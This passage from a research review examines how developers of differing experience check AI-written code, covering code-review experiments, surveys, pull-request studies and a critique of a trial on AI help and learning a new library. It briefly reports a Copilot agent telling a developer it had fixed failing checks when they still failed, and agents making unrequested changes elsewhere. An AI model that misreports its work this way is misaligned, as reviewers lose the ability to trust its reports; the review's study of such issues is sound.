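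Some participants struggled even with all this information. The AI would suggest a wrong fix, AutoProof would reject it, and the participant would try to patch the suggestion and repeat the cycle. This happened mostly on the two hardest tasks. Someone reviewing ordinary code usually has only tests, rather than a tool like AutoProof, to catch wrong fixes.

Zare and Assal studied the security of code from novice and experienced developers, with and without Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. According to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), Copilot generally made no difference for either group. This doesn't support the idea that AI help makes novices' code less secure while experienced developers correct for it. But the two groups may still have differed from each other, and code security is a different measure from the number of faults a person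 finds in someone else's code.

In the last experiment, reported in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five people with one year of programming experience and five with three years rated 30 AI-written explanations of faults. All ten came from a university's online programming platform, so even the three-year group were hardly experienced professional developers. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on readability, usefulness, conciseness, relevance and accuracy, without knowing that an AI had written it. The one-year group gave higher scores on all five. The three-year group distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of AI model, especially on conciseness and relevance.

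Xu and colleagues attribute the more experienced raters' stricter ratings to critical thinking that grows with experience. Similarly, Kudriavtseva et al. surveyed 105 developers and found that the more experienced ones trusted the security of AI-generated code less. But the stricter raters in Xu and colleagues' experiment may simply have had a higher threshold for approval, with no better ability to tell good explanations from bad. The experiment included only cases in which the AI had correctly located the fault, and raters saw the corrected program alongside the faulty one, so the generous ratings may have been deserved. Testing whether more experienced people recognize bad explanations would have required including some that were wrong.

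### The missing comparison

The most direct test of whether experience helps people check an agent's work would be to give junior and senior developers the same faulty AI-written code and count the faults each group finds. None of these experiments does this, though they test related questions.

Other AI experiments that Mali and colleagues review don't show whether experienced developers find more errors. Mozannar and colleagues compared how often people with different levels of experience accepted an assistant's suggestions, but said their results couldn't establish whether experience made a difference. Acceptance rates alone also don't measure judgment, because accepting a suggestion may be the right decision. Becker and colleagues ran a randomized trial on real open-source work but recruited only experienced developers, so the trial had no less experienced group for comparison.

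Studies of people reviewing human-written code can partly substitute for studies of people reviewing agent-written code. A reader needs the same knowledge to see that a function rounds down when it should round up, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and a missing check for negative numbers is no easier to spot in an agent's code. The low detection rates in the vacation and password experiments therefore probably carry over, at least roughly, to similar faults in agent-written code.

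The experiments can't replace a direct test with agent-written code where reviewers rely on cues about who wrote it. Clumsy naming or a messy structure may prompt an experienced reviewer to slow down, because a careless colleague often makes several mistakes at once. An agent, however, can put a serious error into tidy, well-documented code. If experienced reviewers depend on such cues, they could lose part of their advantage. They could also gain an advantage if they have learned which mistakes agents tend to make. Both possibilities are guesses. The experiments also didn't require anyone to keep reading carefully at the end of a long queue. Participants read one change or a few small programs, whereas an agent can deliver a new change every few minutes.

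Buyakofu, Singh and Bacchelli have invited Java programmers to take part in an experiment on code review. Participants do two reviews and may use a built-in AI chat assistant. The experiment could show how people use AI while reviewing, but the invitation doesn't mention comparing participants by experience or having them review AI-written code.

A direct test would have developers review both sound and faulty changes without warning them that faults are present. Testing each person on several faults would give a more precise answer than testing them on one, provided the analysis accounted for the correlation between one person's answers. The hardest part would be recruiting juniors and seniors who know the codebase, and others at both levels who don't. Without all four groups, the researchers couldn't tell whether a senior's advantage came from years in the profession or years on that project.

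### What an experienced reviewer may have that others lack

If there were a strong general ability to find errors, people who found one fault in a program would also tend to find another. Besides the security flaw, the vacation code contained a corner-case error, which 76 of the 146 reviewers found. Braz and colleagues detected no relation between finding that error and finding the vulnerability. The test is weak because it included only two faults per person, but the result is consistent with the weak link between years of programming and performance on comprehension tasks.

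The reviewers' own explanations suggest that catching some flaws depends on knowledge, while catching others depends more on attention and habit. People who missed the SQL injection even after a warning mostly said that they lacked the knowledge or experience, and one hadn't known that it was a vulnerability. Any programmer knows that numbers can be negative, and those who missed the negative number of days more often blamed a lack of attention or said that they had been looking at other aspects of the code. The people who caught this flaw tended to mention a habit of checking whatever the user can enter. A short course could teach developers about SQL injection, but a habit of checking input probably takes longer to develop, and a programmer can work for twenty years without developing it.

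Particular past experiences seem to matter more than career length. Of the 33 people in the password experiment who got no security instructions, only one noticed the sensitive data in the log. That person worked at a bank that, according to Braz and colleagues, sent warning emails about this mistake. Another reviewer, who had a checklist but didn't need it, had once held a job that included preventing the same mistake. Someone who didn't know about the weaknesses of MD5 judged it a good choice. Records from Google's Chromium browser project show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Files were less likely to contain vulnerabilities when their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities, while files with more reviewers tended to have more vulnerabilities. Developers who work on vulnerabilities may differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the practice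 made them better reviewers.

All this is consistent with both the practice view and the teaching view, because the bank employee learned from an email received during real work. The employee needed to have seen this kind of mistake before, and an employer can arrange that for someone in their first year.

Of the advantages that experience can bring, knowledge of the codebase is the one these experiments are least able to measure. Like Braz and colleagues, Tufano and colleagues avoided code that required special knowledge. At work, senior developers usually know the codebase well, because they have often been on the project for years and may have written the code the agent is changing. They may well catch more faults in their own team's code than in the experiments, but might lose much of that advantage after moving to another team.

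A reviewer can also run the program, which may compensate for weaker reading. The vulnerability experiments displayed the code in a browser-based review tool, so their results are about reading. Tufano and colleagues supplied programs that people could run, along with basic tests, but didn't compare the reviewers who ran them with those who didn't. The vacation experiment gives a small hint that running code helps. Braz and colleagues asked about several security practices, and the only one related to finding the negative-number flaw was how often people had found dynamic analysis tools, which examine a program while it runs, helpful for finding vulnerabilities. With several practices tested, this could be chance. A junior who runs the vacation program and enters −5 will see the employee receive money, whereas a senior who only reads the code has to work out that this could happen, though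 both have to think of trying a negative number.

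## How less experienced developers handle agent-written code in practice

Most people who use AI to write code, including those with little programming experience, know that the result can be wrong. They often miss faults anyway, because they don't suspect the particular code in front of them or don't know which test would expose the fault. The evidence for this comes from one survey and a few small observation studies. Records of real pull requests show what happens afterwards, when someone else may have to deal with code that its author couldn't check.

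### What people say they do

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who "vibe code", meaning they tell an AI what software they want, judge the result mostly by running it, and ask again if it fails. The respondents were 54 non-developers with no formal training or professional experience, 54 novices who had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and 54 professionals who wrote, maintained or reviewed code in a job or in research.

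The three groups did not differ significantly on any of six statements they rated about the quality of AI-generated code, such as that it is fragile or that it looks correct but hides deeper problems. Typical answers ranged from neutral to agreement.

The groups differed more in how they said they handled AI-generated code. About 45% of professionals said they always check it before using it, while about 45% of novices said they often do. Only non-developers included people who said they never check. After an error, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of debugging by hand, and novices did not differ significantly from either group. Non-developers were also the most likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code, with no significant difference between novices and professionals.

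Fawzy and colleagues call this pattern a "perception–action gap", in which people at every level know the risks but the ability to evaluate, debug and verify code still depends on experience. They offer it as a hypothesis for others to test by observing what people do. It calls for caution partly because the answers about checking depend on the question. When the survey asked people whether they test or review AI-generated code carefully, all three groups agreed about equally. The similar opinions of code quality are also hard to interpret, because everyone may have heard the same warnings about AI, and someone can agree that such code hides problems without knowing where to look for them.

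The survey is also weaker evidence about junior developers than its headline suggests. A graduate in a first programming job would count as a professional, and the clearest differences are between professionals and people who don't program for a living or as a course of study. The boundaries between groups are also unclear, since 25 of the 96 people who classified themselves twice, about four weeks apart, chose a different group the second time. Three-quarters of all participants used ChatGPT, so many answers probably describe work with a chat assistant, where the person sees each piece of code before placing it.

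Fawzy and colleagues then added three measures of practice to their analysis: how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it, and how much they coded without it. With these included, a person's group no longer predicted any of the habits. Each step up the scale for coding without vibe coding went with about 15% higher odds of checking more often and 15% lower odds of relying more on asking again. These results fit the practice view, but careful people may also choose to write more of their own code. In addition, 46% of the non-developers never coded without vibe coding, so this measure overlaps heavily with the groups whose differences it is meant to explain.

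### Where a check goes wrong

Observing people can show whether the checks they say they do are useful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied automated checks did not catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality.

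One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, and a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge might not either. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. As with the paging function, the tester has to choose an input for which the faulty and correct code give different answers.

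The table shows how far people got in the 71 attempts with usable results.

| Where the checking ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but with no particular fault in mind | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the fault | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the fault, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

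Very few people skipped checking altogether. The most common failure was a vague check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to review its own code. One participant said they assumed the solution was correct when the tests and supplied checks passed. Another noticed that the supplied example didn't include mixed-case text, which the task required the code to handle, and found the fault by testing that case.

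Participants also felt confident after vague checks. In 79% of the attempts where the fault remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of these faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Dissanayake and colleagues report that the beginners were not correspondingly less confident. The table combines all levels of experience, and most participants called themselves intermediate, so it can't show whether beginners get stuck at an earlier stage.

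Some of these people improved after seeing how their solutions to the first three tasks had performed. In the next three, they fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. They made extra checks as often as before, but more of them addressed what the task required. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement, but the improvement also resembles the effect of the warnings in the vacation and password experiments, where reviewers found flaws once someone told them to look.

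Experienced developers also leave checking to the agent. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sorted ten experienced users of GitHub Copilot into four types. The types who most often asked the agent to check its own code spent the least time testing it themselves from the command line. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, people at all three levels were about equally likely to ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes. An experienced developer may know when the agent's checking is good enough, but neither study tested this.

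### Watching novices get stuck

Two studies of chat assistants and autocomplete observed novices closely enough to show how they go wrong. The older one, *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), recorded the screens, eye movements and spoken thoughts of 21 students in a first programming course. The students had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that reads numbers until the user enters zero and then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. They could use ChatGPT and Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next lines as they typed.

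About half of the students struggled. One read the assignment twice but mistakenly began writing a program to count even and odd numbers. Copilot generated nearly all of the wrong program based on the student's variable names. When the output didn't match what was expected, the student asked ChatGPT how to find an absolute value, which had nothing to do with the problem. ChatGPT then correctly pointed out that some variables had no starting value, and fixing this made the student feel close to finishing. The student next blamed the spacing of the output. They realized they had solved the wrong problem only after looking at the assignment several more times, and then finished within three minutes.

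Another student had the right plan until Copilot suggested adding each number to a running total, which the assignment didn't call for. The student accepted the line and created the variable it needed. The student later corrected the approach, but the counts still came out wrong, again because of missing starting values. ChatGPT said the code looked correct and identified the fault only after the student reported that the program wasn't counting negative numbers. The student had noticed this by running the program but couldn't trace the cause.

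A third student asked ChatGPT for instructions without the full answer, read the first of six steps, and scrolled down to the code. After copying it, the student asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" After more copying and small repairs, the final program passed every test.

The students who finished quickly also used AI. One compared each of Copilot's suggestions with the assignment before accepting it and finished in five minutes. Another accepted only 2 of 20 suggestions and finished in under seven minutes. On average, students who struggled accepted 34% of Copilot's suggestions and the others 25%, but some of the fastest accepted about 30%, so acceptance rate is a poor indicator of whether someone is exercising judgment. The fast students knew what they wanted to write and could reject whatever didn't fit. Prather and colleagues connect this with what the computer scientist Marvin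 Minsky called negative expertise, which means knowing what doesn't work.

Prather and colleagues conclude that AI could be widening the gap between stronger and weaker students. The gap in finished programs narrowed, with 20 of the 21 students completing the task, compared with 20 of 31 in an earlier study without AI. Their concern is about understanding, because students who would once have run out of time and known they were stuck now finished and thought they had done well. The researchers didn't test what anyone could do without AI afterwards, so they can't say how much the struggling students had learned. A current coding agent could write this whole program from the assignment text, and a student using one might never get visibly stuck.

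The recordings also give a reason to distrust surveys. One student said ChatGPT had helped validate their own initial problem solving, when it had supplied the solution. A fast student said they hadn't used Copilot, but the researchers had watched them type out some of its suggestions character by character.

In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave a harder debugging task to eight university students who knew some machine learning but weren't experts. Each student got a script that trains a model to predict whether a person has a high income, with three problems planted in it, and could use ChatGPT freely. The model could fit its training data too closely, the script split the data without shuffling it first, and high earners were too rare in the data for the model to learn about them well.

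Every participant identified at least one of the three problems and fixed it or tried to, and two participants fixed all three. But changes could also make the results worse. The untouched script scored 0.16 on a measure of accuracy, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. Participants' final scores ranged from 0 to 0.28. Fixing a conventional bug usually makes a failing test pass, but here participants had to judge whether different numbers meant a better model, and many didn't know which numbers to look at.

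Bo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of turn. In some, the participant led by asking a specific question based on a plan. In others, the assistant led, as when a participant asked what was wrong with the code and followed the answer. Four of the five best scorers led in at least half of their turns. Participants who followed tended to accept bad advice, while those who led more often ignored good advice. Leading also failed when the plan was wrong. One participant asked for code to put the data on a common scale, which this kind of model doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied it without a warning. Open questions could produce ten or more suggestions, which a novice had no way to rank.

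Participants' scores on a five-question knowledge quiz before the task closely tracked their final results, but their ratings of their own experience did not. With eight participants, this is only weak evidence that subject knowledge limits how well someone can supervise the assistant. Participants also knew from the start that the script was faulty, so the study is about finding and fixing errors. All eight thought they had learned something, mostly details such as the names of settings, but they felt no more confident about debugging machine-learning code.

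### What project records add

In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) analyzed 22,953 public pull requests that 1,719 people made with coding agents on GitHub, where many programmers share code. They measured experience by dividing each person's total commits (saved sets of changes) by the age of their GitHub account, and split the group at the median.

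Pull requests from the less experienced half of developers contained 2.15 times as many commits and changed 1.47 times as many files as those from the more experienced half. They received 4.52 times as many review comments, had a 31% lower acceptance rate and took 5.16 times as long to merge. Asdaque and colleagues conclude that less experienced developers use agents to produce more code and shift the work of verifying it onto reviewers.

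The ratios are large partly because the averages are small. For routine maintenance, pull requests averaged 0.86 review comments in the less experienced half and 0.13 in the other, so most changes in either group probably drew no comments. Differences in the tasks may explain some of the gap, since a new feature needs more discussion than a corrected typo. They can't explain all of it, because the less experienced half had lower acceptance rates in ten of the eleven categories of work, including documentation (75% compared with 93%).

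Measuring experience by commit counts is a bigger problem. It could put a programmer with twenty years at a company that keeps its code private in the less experienced half, and a student who commits every few minutes in the more experienced half. Asdaque and colleagues acknowledge that commit counts mix up activity with skill.

In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) measured experience within each project instead. They ranked each project's developers by the share of its finished pull requests they had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth "core" and the rest "peripheral". The data cover 9,427 agent-made pull requests, 1,456 from core developers and 7,971 from peripheral ones.

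| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Review comments per pull request, where there were any (median) | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Accepted changes that the developer edited first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged after passing all automated checks | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Merged with no automated checks run | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Acceptance is practically the same in the two groups, whereas Asdaque and colleagues found a large gap. The results may differ because the studies measure experience differently. A peripheral developer can be a veteran who is new to the project, and Cynthia and colleagues excluded anyone with no pull requests before 2025, which removes most true beginners.

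The differences in reviewing are modest. Core developers commented somewhat more and often proposed another way to solve the problem, while peripheral developers more often asked for the code to be reorganized. In the sample the researchers read closely, peripheral developers raised no concerns about memory use, file use or the timing of simultaneous operations, where faults are hard to see in a diff. But the overall mix of topics didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the absence of those concerns could be chance.

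The contrast between core and peripheral developers is clearest when automated checks fail. A core developer asked Copilot to make a web page remember a user's chosen view. The code worked but failed a formatting check, so the developer corrected the formatting, cleaned up the agent's tests and merged the change once every check passed. In another project, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to move a set of tests to a new system. When the checks failed, the developer told Copilot, which replied that it had fixed the problem, but the checks failed again. After several such rounds, the developer accepted the change with two checks still failing.

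Differences between projects may explain such cases as much as differences between developers. The figures on checks cover only changes that the same person assigned to the agent and then merged, and some projects may have had no checks to run. Core developers used agents mostly for documentation and tests, while peripheral developers used them evenly across those tasks, bug fixes and new features.

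Maintainers may also favor contributors they know. Among accepted changes, 86% of those from core developers went into the project's main branch, compared with 78% of those from peripheral developers. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier research in which a contributor's reputation affected whether maintainers merged a change. A newcomer's pull request could therefore attract more questions than the same code from a trusted colleague, in which case comment counts would overstate the problems in the newcomer's code.

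Neither study establishes with certainty who used AI, or how much. Cynthia and colleagues identified agents' work by traces such as branch names and co-author lines, so they would have counted code pasted from a chat window as human-written. Asdaque and colleagues removed bot and agent accounts, which may have excluded changes that an agent submitted under its own name at a person's request. The records also don't show whether developers read the code carefully before submitting it.

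### Passing the checking to someone else

Even with these doubts, an author who can't check agent-written code can create work for someone who can. Suppose a junior developer submits the paging function from the first section, and a senior reviewer asks what happens with 105 records. The junior can't answer, so they just pass the question to the agent, which corrects the function and also changes the code that calls it. The reviewer, who has already found the fault and worked out a test for it, now has to read both changes.

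Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that after each fix they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. They also found agent-written code harder to troubleshoot than code they had written themselves. A reviewer in another part of the team is at least as unfamiliar with the code and can't count on the author to explain it.

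Asdaque and colleagues read the 15 most heavily discussed feature requests from their less experienced group and found two recurring difficulties. Some code was correct but didn't suit the system that had to run it. In one case, the developer kept submitting new time limits to the project's automated checks, probably because they couldn't reproduce the conditions on their own computer. Other code didn't follow the project's rules. A developer adding a user feedback feature had trouble fitting the agent's code to the project's privacy and integration standards. Even a skilled programmer who is new to a project may not know such rules exist until a reviewer mentions them. Because the sample included only the most heavily discussed requests, it doesn't show how often these difficulties occur.

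Many projects may have no second reader to pass the work to. Cynthia and colleagues studied 6,819 accepted pull requests and found that in 93% of them, the same person assigned the task to an agent and merged the result. Only 22% had any review comments. When a change had no comments, the person who gave the agent the task was the only one in a position to notice a mistake, unless someone else read the change without commenting.

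## The 2026 trial of AI help and learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin's main result was that developers who used an AI assistant while working with an unfamiliar library knew less about it minutes later than developers who did the same work without AI. Surveys and project records can't show whether relying on AI weakens people's skills, because those who rely on it may have been weaker programmers to begin with. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who could use AI, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the AI.

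### Two tasks and a quiz

Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow. For example, a program can request 100 records from a server and handle each one as it arrives, instead of waiting for one before requesting the next. In Trio, such jobs run inside a "nursery", a block of code that doesn't end until every job in it has finished.

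Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people through a crowd-work platform and paid each a flat $150. All said they had more than a year of Python experience, coded in Python at least weekly, had tried AI coding assistants and had never used Trio. Half worked with AI and half without.

Everyone began with a short Python exercise without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Both groups had instructions, starter code, examples and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete, correct solutions to both tasks. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could. According to Anthropic's own account of the trial, *How AI assistance impacts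 the formation of coding skills* (2026), participants also knew that a quiz would follow.

Nobody could use AI for the quiz. Its 14 questions were worth 27 points and covered seven Trio concepts. There were three types:

- **Conceptual questions** asked how the library works, such as what happens to a parent task when nothing handles an error in one of its child tasks.
- **Code-reading questions** asked what a program does, such as when each of its tasks starts and ends.
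- **Debugging questions** asked what is wrong with a piece of code, such as one that opens a nursery incorrectly.

The researchers reason that a supervisor needs debugging skill to find and understand faults in AI-generated code, reading skill to verify the code before release, and conceptual knowledge to judge whether the code uses the library as intended. They left out questions that require writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search or an AI query.

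One of the seven concepts is that Trio's `start_soon` command starts a job but returns nothing, so the program has to collect the job's result some other way, such as by having the job add it to a list. If an agent writes `record = nursery.start_soon(fetch, 105)`, the line looks natural, but `record` will never contain the customer's record. A reviewer who knows the command can see the mistake immediately, while one who doesn't might approve the change.

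One participant called the debugging questions "bug-finding questions", so people taking the quiz apparently knew when there was a bug to find, unlike most reviewers.

### What went wrong in the pilots

The researchers ran four pilot studies, with a total of 186 people, to arrive at this design. In the first, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, copying the instructions into an AI tool and pasting back the results. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the second pilot, but about 25% still used it. They then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check participants' screen recordings. This kind of cheating makes the two groups more alike, which hides part of any effect. It is also a reason to distrust remote studies where researchers cannot check whether the unaided group used AI.

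In the third pilot, some people scrolled between quiz questions to find answers in the code shown elsewhere, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages. They also cut the tasks from five to two, because with five, AI users could meet more concepts just by completing more tasks.

In the fourth pilot, only 60% of the unaided group finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group. Some unaided participants struggled with ordinary Python, such as formatting text, so the researchers added hints about this for the main trial. The difference in quiz scores was very large (d = 1.7, a measure explained below), but the pilot had only 20 participants, and small pilots often exaggerate effects. The researchers planned the main trial around an effect half that size.

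### The difference in scores

The table shows the main results. The averages come from Anthropic, and the other figures come from Shen and Tamkin.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the two tasks | about 23 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| Did not finish the second task | 0 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Errors met while coding (median) | 1 | 3 |

The effect size for the quiz was d = 0.738, meaning the group averages were about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who worked without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The difference is substantial, but many AI users still scored higher than many people who worked without it.

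The p-value was 0.010, meaning that if AI made no difference to learning, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 1 in 100 such trials. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 27 percentage points.

The widely repeated figure of 17% doesn't match the difference Shen and Tamkin report, which is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or 15.4%. Averages of 50% and 67%, which would give the 17% figure, require a difference of about 4.6 points, and rounding can't account for that much. Anthropic's description of the results chart gives the unaided average as about 65%, which fits the smaller difference. Shen and Tamkin revised the paper on February 1, 2026, but their revision note lists only typos in the participant table and a corrected link. The discrepancy doesn't change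 the conclusion. Both figures are differences in percentage points; in relative terms, the AI group's average was roughly a quarter below the other group's.

The groups weren't perfectly matched. Before the trial, everyone took a five-question test on asynchronous programming. Six people in the unaided group got every question right, compared with three in the AI group. Differences like this arise by chance in small trials, and this one may have contributed a little to the gap. When the researchers adjusted for how long people took on the warm-up exercise, the effect hardly changed (d = 0.725).

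The difference in time could be due to chance (p = 0.391). It probably understates how much AI helped, because four people in the unaided group were stopped at 35 minutes before they had finished. Those four may also have learned less about the second task, which would have narrowed the quiz gap.

The AI assistant could do both tasks on request, but it saved less time than one might expect, mainly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing queries. Some spent several minutes on a single query, rereading the instructions and rewording the question. Shen and Tamkin think this effort may have helped people learn. That is one reason they expect coding agents, which need fewer questions, to reduce learning more than the assistant did.

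### Debugging suffered most, reading least

The abstract lists code reading among the abilities that AI use impairs, but the evidence is weakest for that ability. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. The researchers hadn't planned to compare question types, and with 14 questions across three types, there were only a few of each. They also don't report a separate test of whether the code-reading gap could be due to chance.

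Participants could already read Python, so the trial shows at most that some of them ended up slightly worse at reading code that uses Trio than they would have been without AI. It doesn't establish that people who use AI fail to learn to read code. Shen and Tamkin expected the gap in reading to be small, because both groups read a good deal of code during the tasks. If they are right, people who use a chat assistant still get much of their practice at reading code but lose more of their practice at debugging. That might not be true of people who use an agent, because they can accept a finished change without reading it.

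Their explanation for the debugging gap is that people learn from running into errors and resolving them. Of the twelve participants who finished both tasks without an error, ten had AI. The kind of error also mattered, because many were mistyped names that anyone can fix without learning about Trio. The group without AI ran into many more errors involving the library's central ideas than the group with AI did.

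For example, a programmer might try to start a job with `start_soon(fetch(105))`. This causes an error, because Trio needs the function and its input separately, as in `start_soon(fetch, 105)`. Another common mistake is to call an asynchronous function without the keyword `await`. The function then never runs, and Python prints a warning. To fix either mistake, the programmer has to find out how Trio runs functions, which the quiz also tested. Someone who asks the assistant for code will probably get the correct line and never make either mistake.

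This is plausible, but the unaided group also spent more time writing code, which could equally explain its higher scores. Within each group, however, people who spent more time writing code scored lower. The researchers attribute this to experience, since stronger programmers write code faster and already know more.

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a critical blog post, points to a group of AI users who repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix their code. They took longer than any other AI users and, on the blogger's reading, ran into the most errors, yet they had the lowest scores. This is a good objection to the claim that spending time and running into errors are enough to teach people, but Shen and Tamkin emphasize resolving errors independently, which this group didn't do. Seven others ran into many errors, fixed them without the assistant and averaged 65%.

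Even if the explanation is right, it covers only part of what a reviewer needs. Python signaled most of the errors in the trial by stopping the program or printing a warning. The paging function from the first section returns the wrong number with no error or warning. People who have resolved many error messages may understand a library better, but they may not have learned to suspect code that appears to work.

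### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns, based on what they asked, how often they asked and how much time they spent coding.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
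| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Relied on the AI to check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

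The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the unaided group, which suggests that people can learn just as much with AI. The two people who had the AI write code and then questioned it did best, although at first they worked much like the people who delegated everything.

But participants chose how to use the assistant, and their reasons for choosing may also explain their scores. Someone may keep asking the assistant for fixes because they are already lost. Someone short of time may hand the second task to the assistant and then do badly on questions about it. Anthropic states that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between how people used AI and how much they learned.

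Comparing the top twelve with the whole unaided group is also misleading, because the better half of any group beats the group's average. The better half of the unaided group would probably have averaged more than 80%. A fair comparison would use only the people in the unaided group who would have asked thoughtful questions if given an assistant, and nobody can identify them.

The patterns also divide the high scorers from the low scorers suspiciously well. The twelve people in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. If the researchers had ranked the AI users by quiz score alone and split the list in the middle, the two halves would have averaged roughly 67% and 33%, assuming a bell curve with the spread that the effect size implies. The match may be this close because the researchers knew the scores when they set the boundaries between patterns. They don't describe any step to prevent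 this.

The small groups add to the uncertainty. The 18-point difference between the top two rows comes from five people. The researchers also counted only nine debugging queries from the entire AI group, including requests to confirm that code was right, so the four people in the iterative debugging pattern made at most nine between them. Across all AI users, those who devoted a larger share of their queries to debugging tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.41), but with so few queries, that could easily reflect one or two people.

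InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* mentions an earlier ten-week experiment in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building websites. Those who used AI more for writing and debugging code tended to get lower grades, while using it for explanations had no significant negative association with grades. This makes the pattern less likely to be due to chance. But these students also chose how to use AI, so weaker students may have asked for more code.

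### Most participants weren't beginners

Press accounts presented the trial as a study of junior developers. DevClass' *Anthropic research* (2026) describes "52 mainly junior software engineers" and concludes that junior developers acquire skills more slowly when they use AI. InfoQ calls the participants "52 junior engineers" in one place and "mostly junior" in another. The description probably comes from Anthropic's own account, which also calls them mostly junior.

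The paper's table of participants, however, shows that 29 of the 52 had coded for seven years or more, 19 for four to six years, and only four for one to three years. (The table's counts for the separate groups contain an error, but these totals agree with its percentages.) Most participants were professional or freelance developers between 25 and 35 years old. They weren't learning to program, but "junior" may still be accurate for some of them, since someone who has coded for seven years, including at school or as a hobby, can still be new to the profession.

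Most of the participants had also done asynchronous programming before. Thirty-eight of the 52 had used asyncio, Python's standard library for this kind of work, so they mainly had to learn how Trio does it.

The unaided group scored higher at every level of experience, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the few newcomers. It suggests that a developer with ten years of experience also learns less about a new tool when AI does part of the work. This matters for supervision because experienced developers often review code that uses tools they haven't learned. The trial is much weaker evidence about people who have AI help from their first day.

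Graham Lee, in *Opinionated Read*, draws a hopeful conclusion from the same data, noting that participants with one to three years of experience finished much faster with AI and that their quiz scores weren't significantly lower. But each group had only two such people, too few for any realistic difference in scores to be significant. The trial therefore can't show that newcomers lose nothing by using AI, or that they lose more than others.

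### What critics dispute

*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the trial can't support any conclusion about whether AI impairs learning, because the two groups worked under such different conditions. Participants worked against the clock on a website built for coding interviews, which apparently lacked the automatic suggestions programmers are used to. Those with AI could get this kind of help from their assistant. According to the review, the trial therefore compared people with tools to people without any, and put the unaided group under more stress.

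The objection is fair about speed but less convincing about learning, because stress and poor tools would be more likely to lower the unaided group's quiz scores, and that group scored higher. Both groups could also search the web during the Trio tasks, and the researchers had added hints about the Python details that slowed people down in the last pilot. Still, having fewer tools may have made people concentrate more. If so, ordinary code completion might also reduce learning, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of AI.

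Time pressure may have hurt learning more in the AI group. All participants had instructions to hurry and earned the same fee however well they did, so those with an assistant had a strong incentive to let it do the work. One wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy." Another had wanted to understand Trio better but didn't take the time. The AI group also rated its own learning lower than the unaided group did. Many AI users therefore seem to have known that they were missing something, unlike the struggling students in the study by Prather and colleagues, who thought they had done well. Developers on tight deadlines may be more likely to behave like these participants than those who set aside a day to learn a library.

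Lee also questions whether the quiz measured skill. People took it right after the tasks, and he asks what the scores would have been four hours, a day or a week later. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that skills take months or years to form, and Anthropic says the trial leaves open whether an immediate quiz predicts longer-term skill. Later experiments have tested people after a delay. The quiz also required people to answer from memory. One person in the unaided group thought they would have done much better if they could have looked at their code, as a reviewer usually can.

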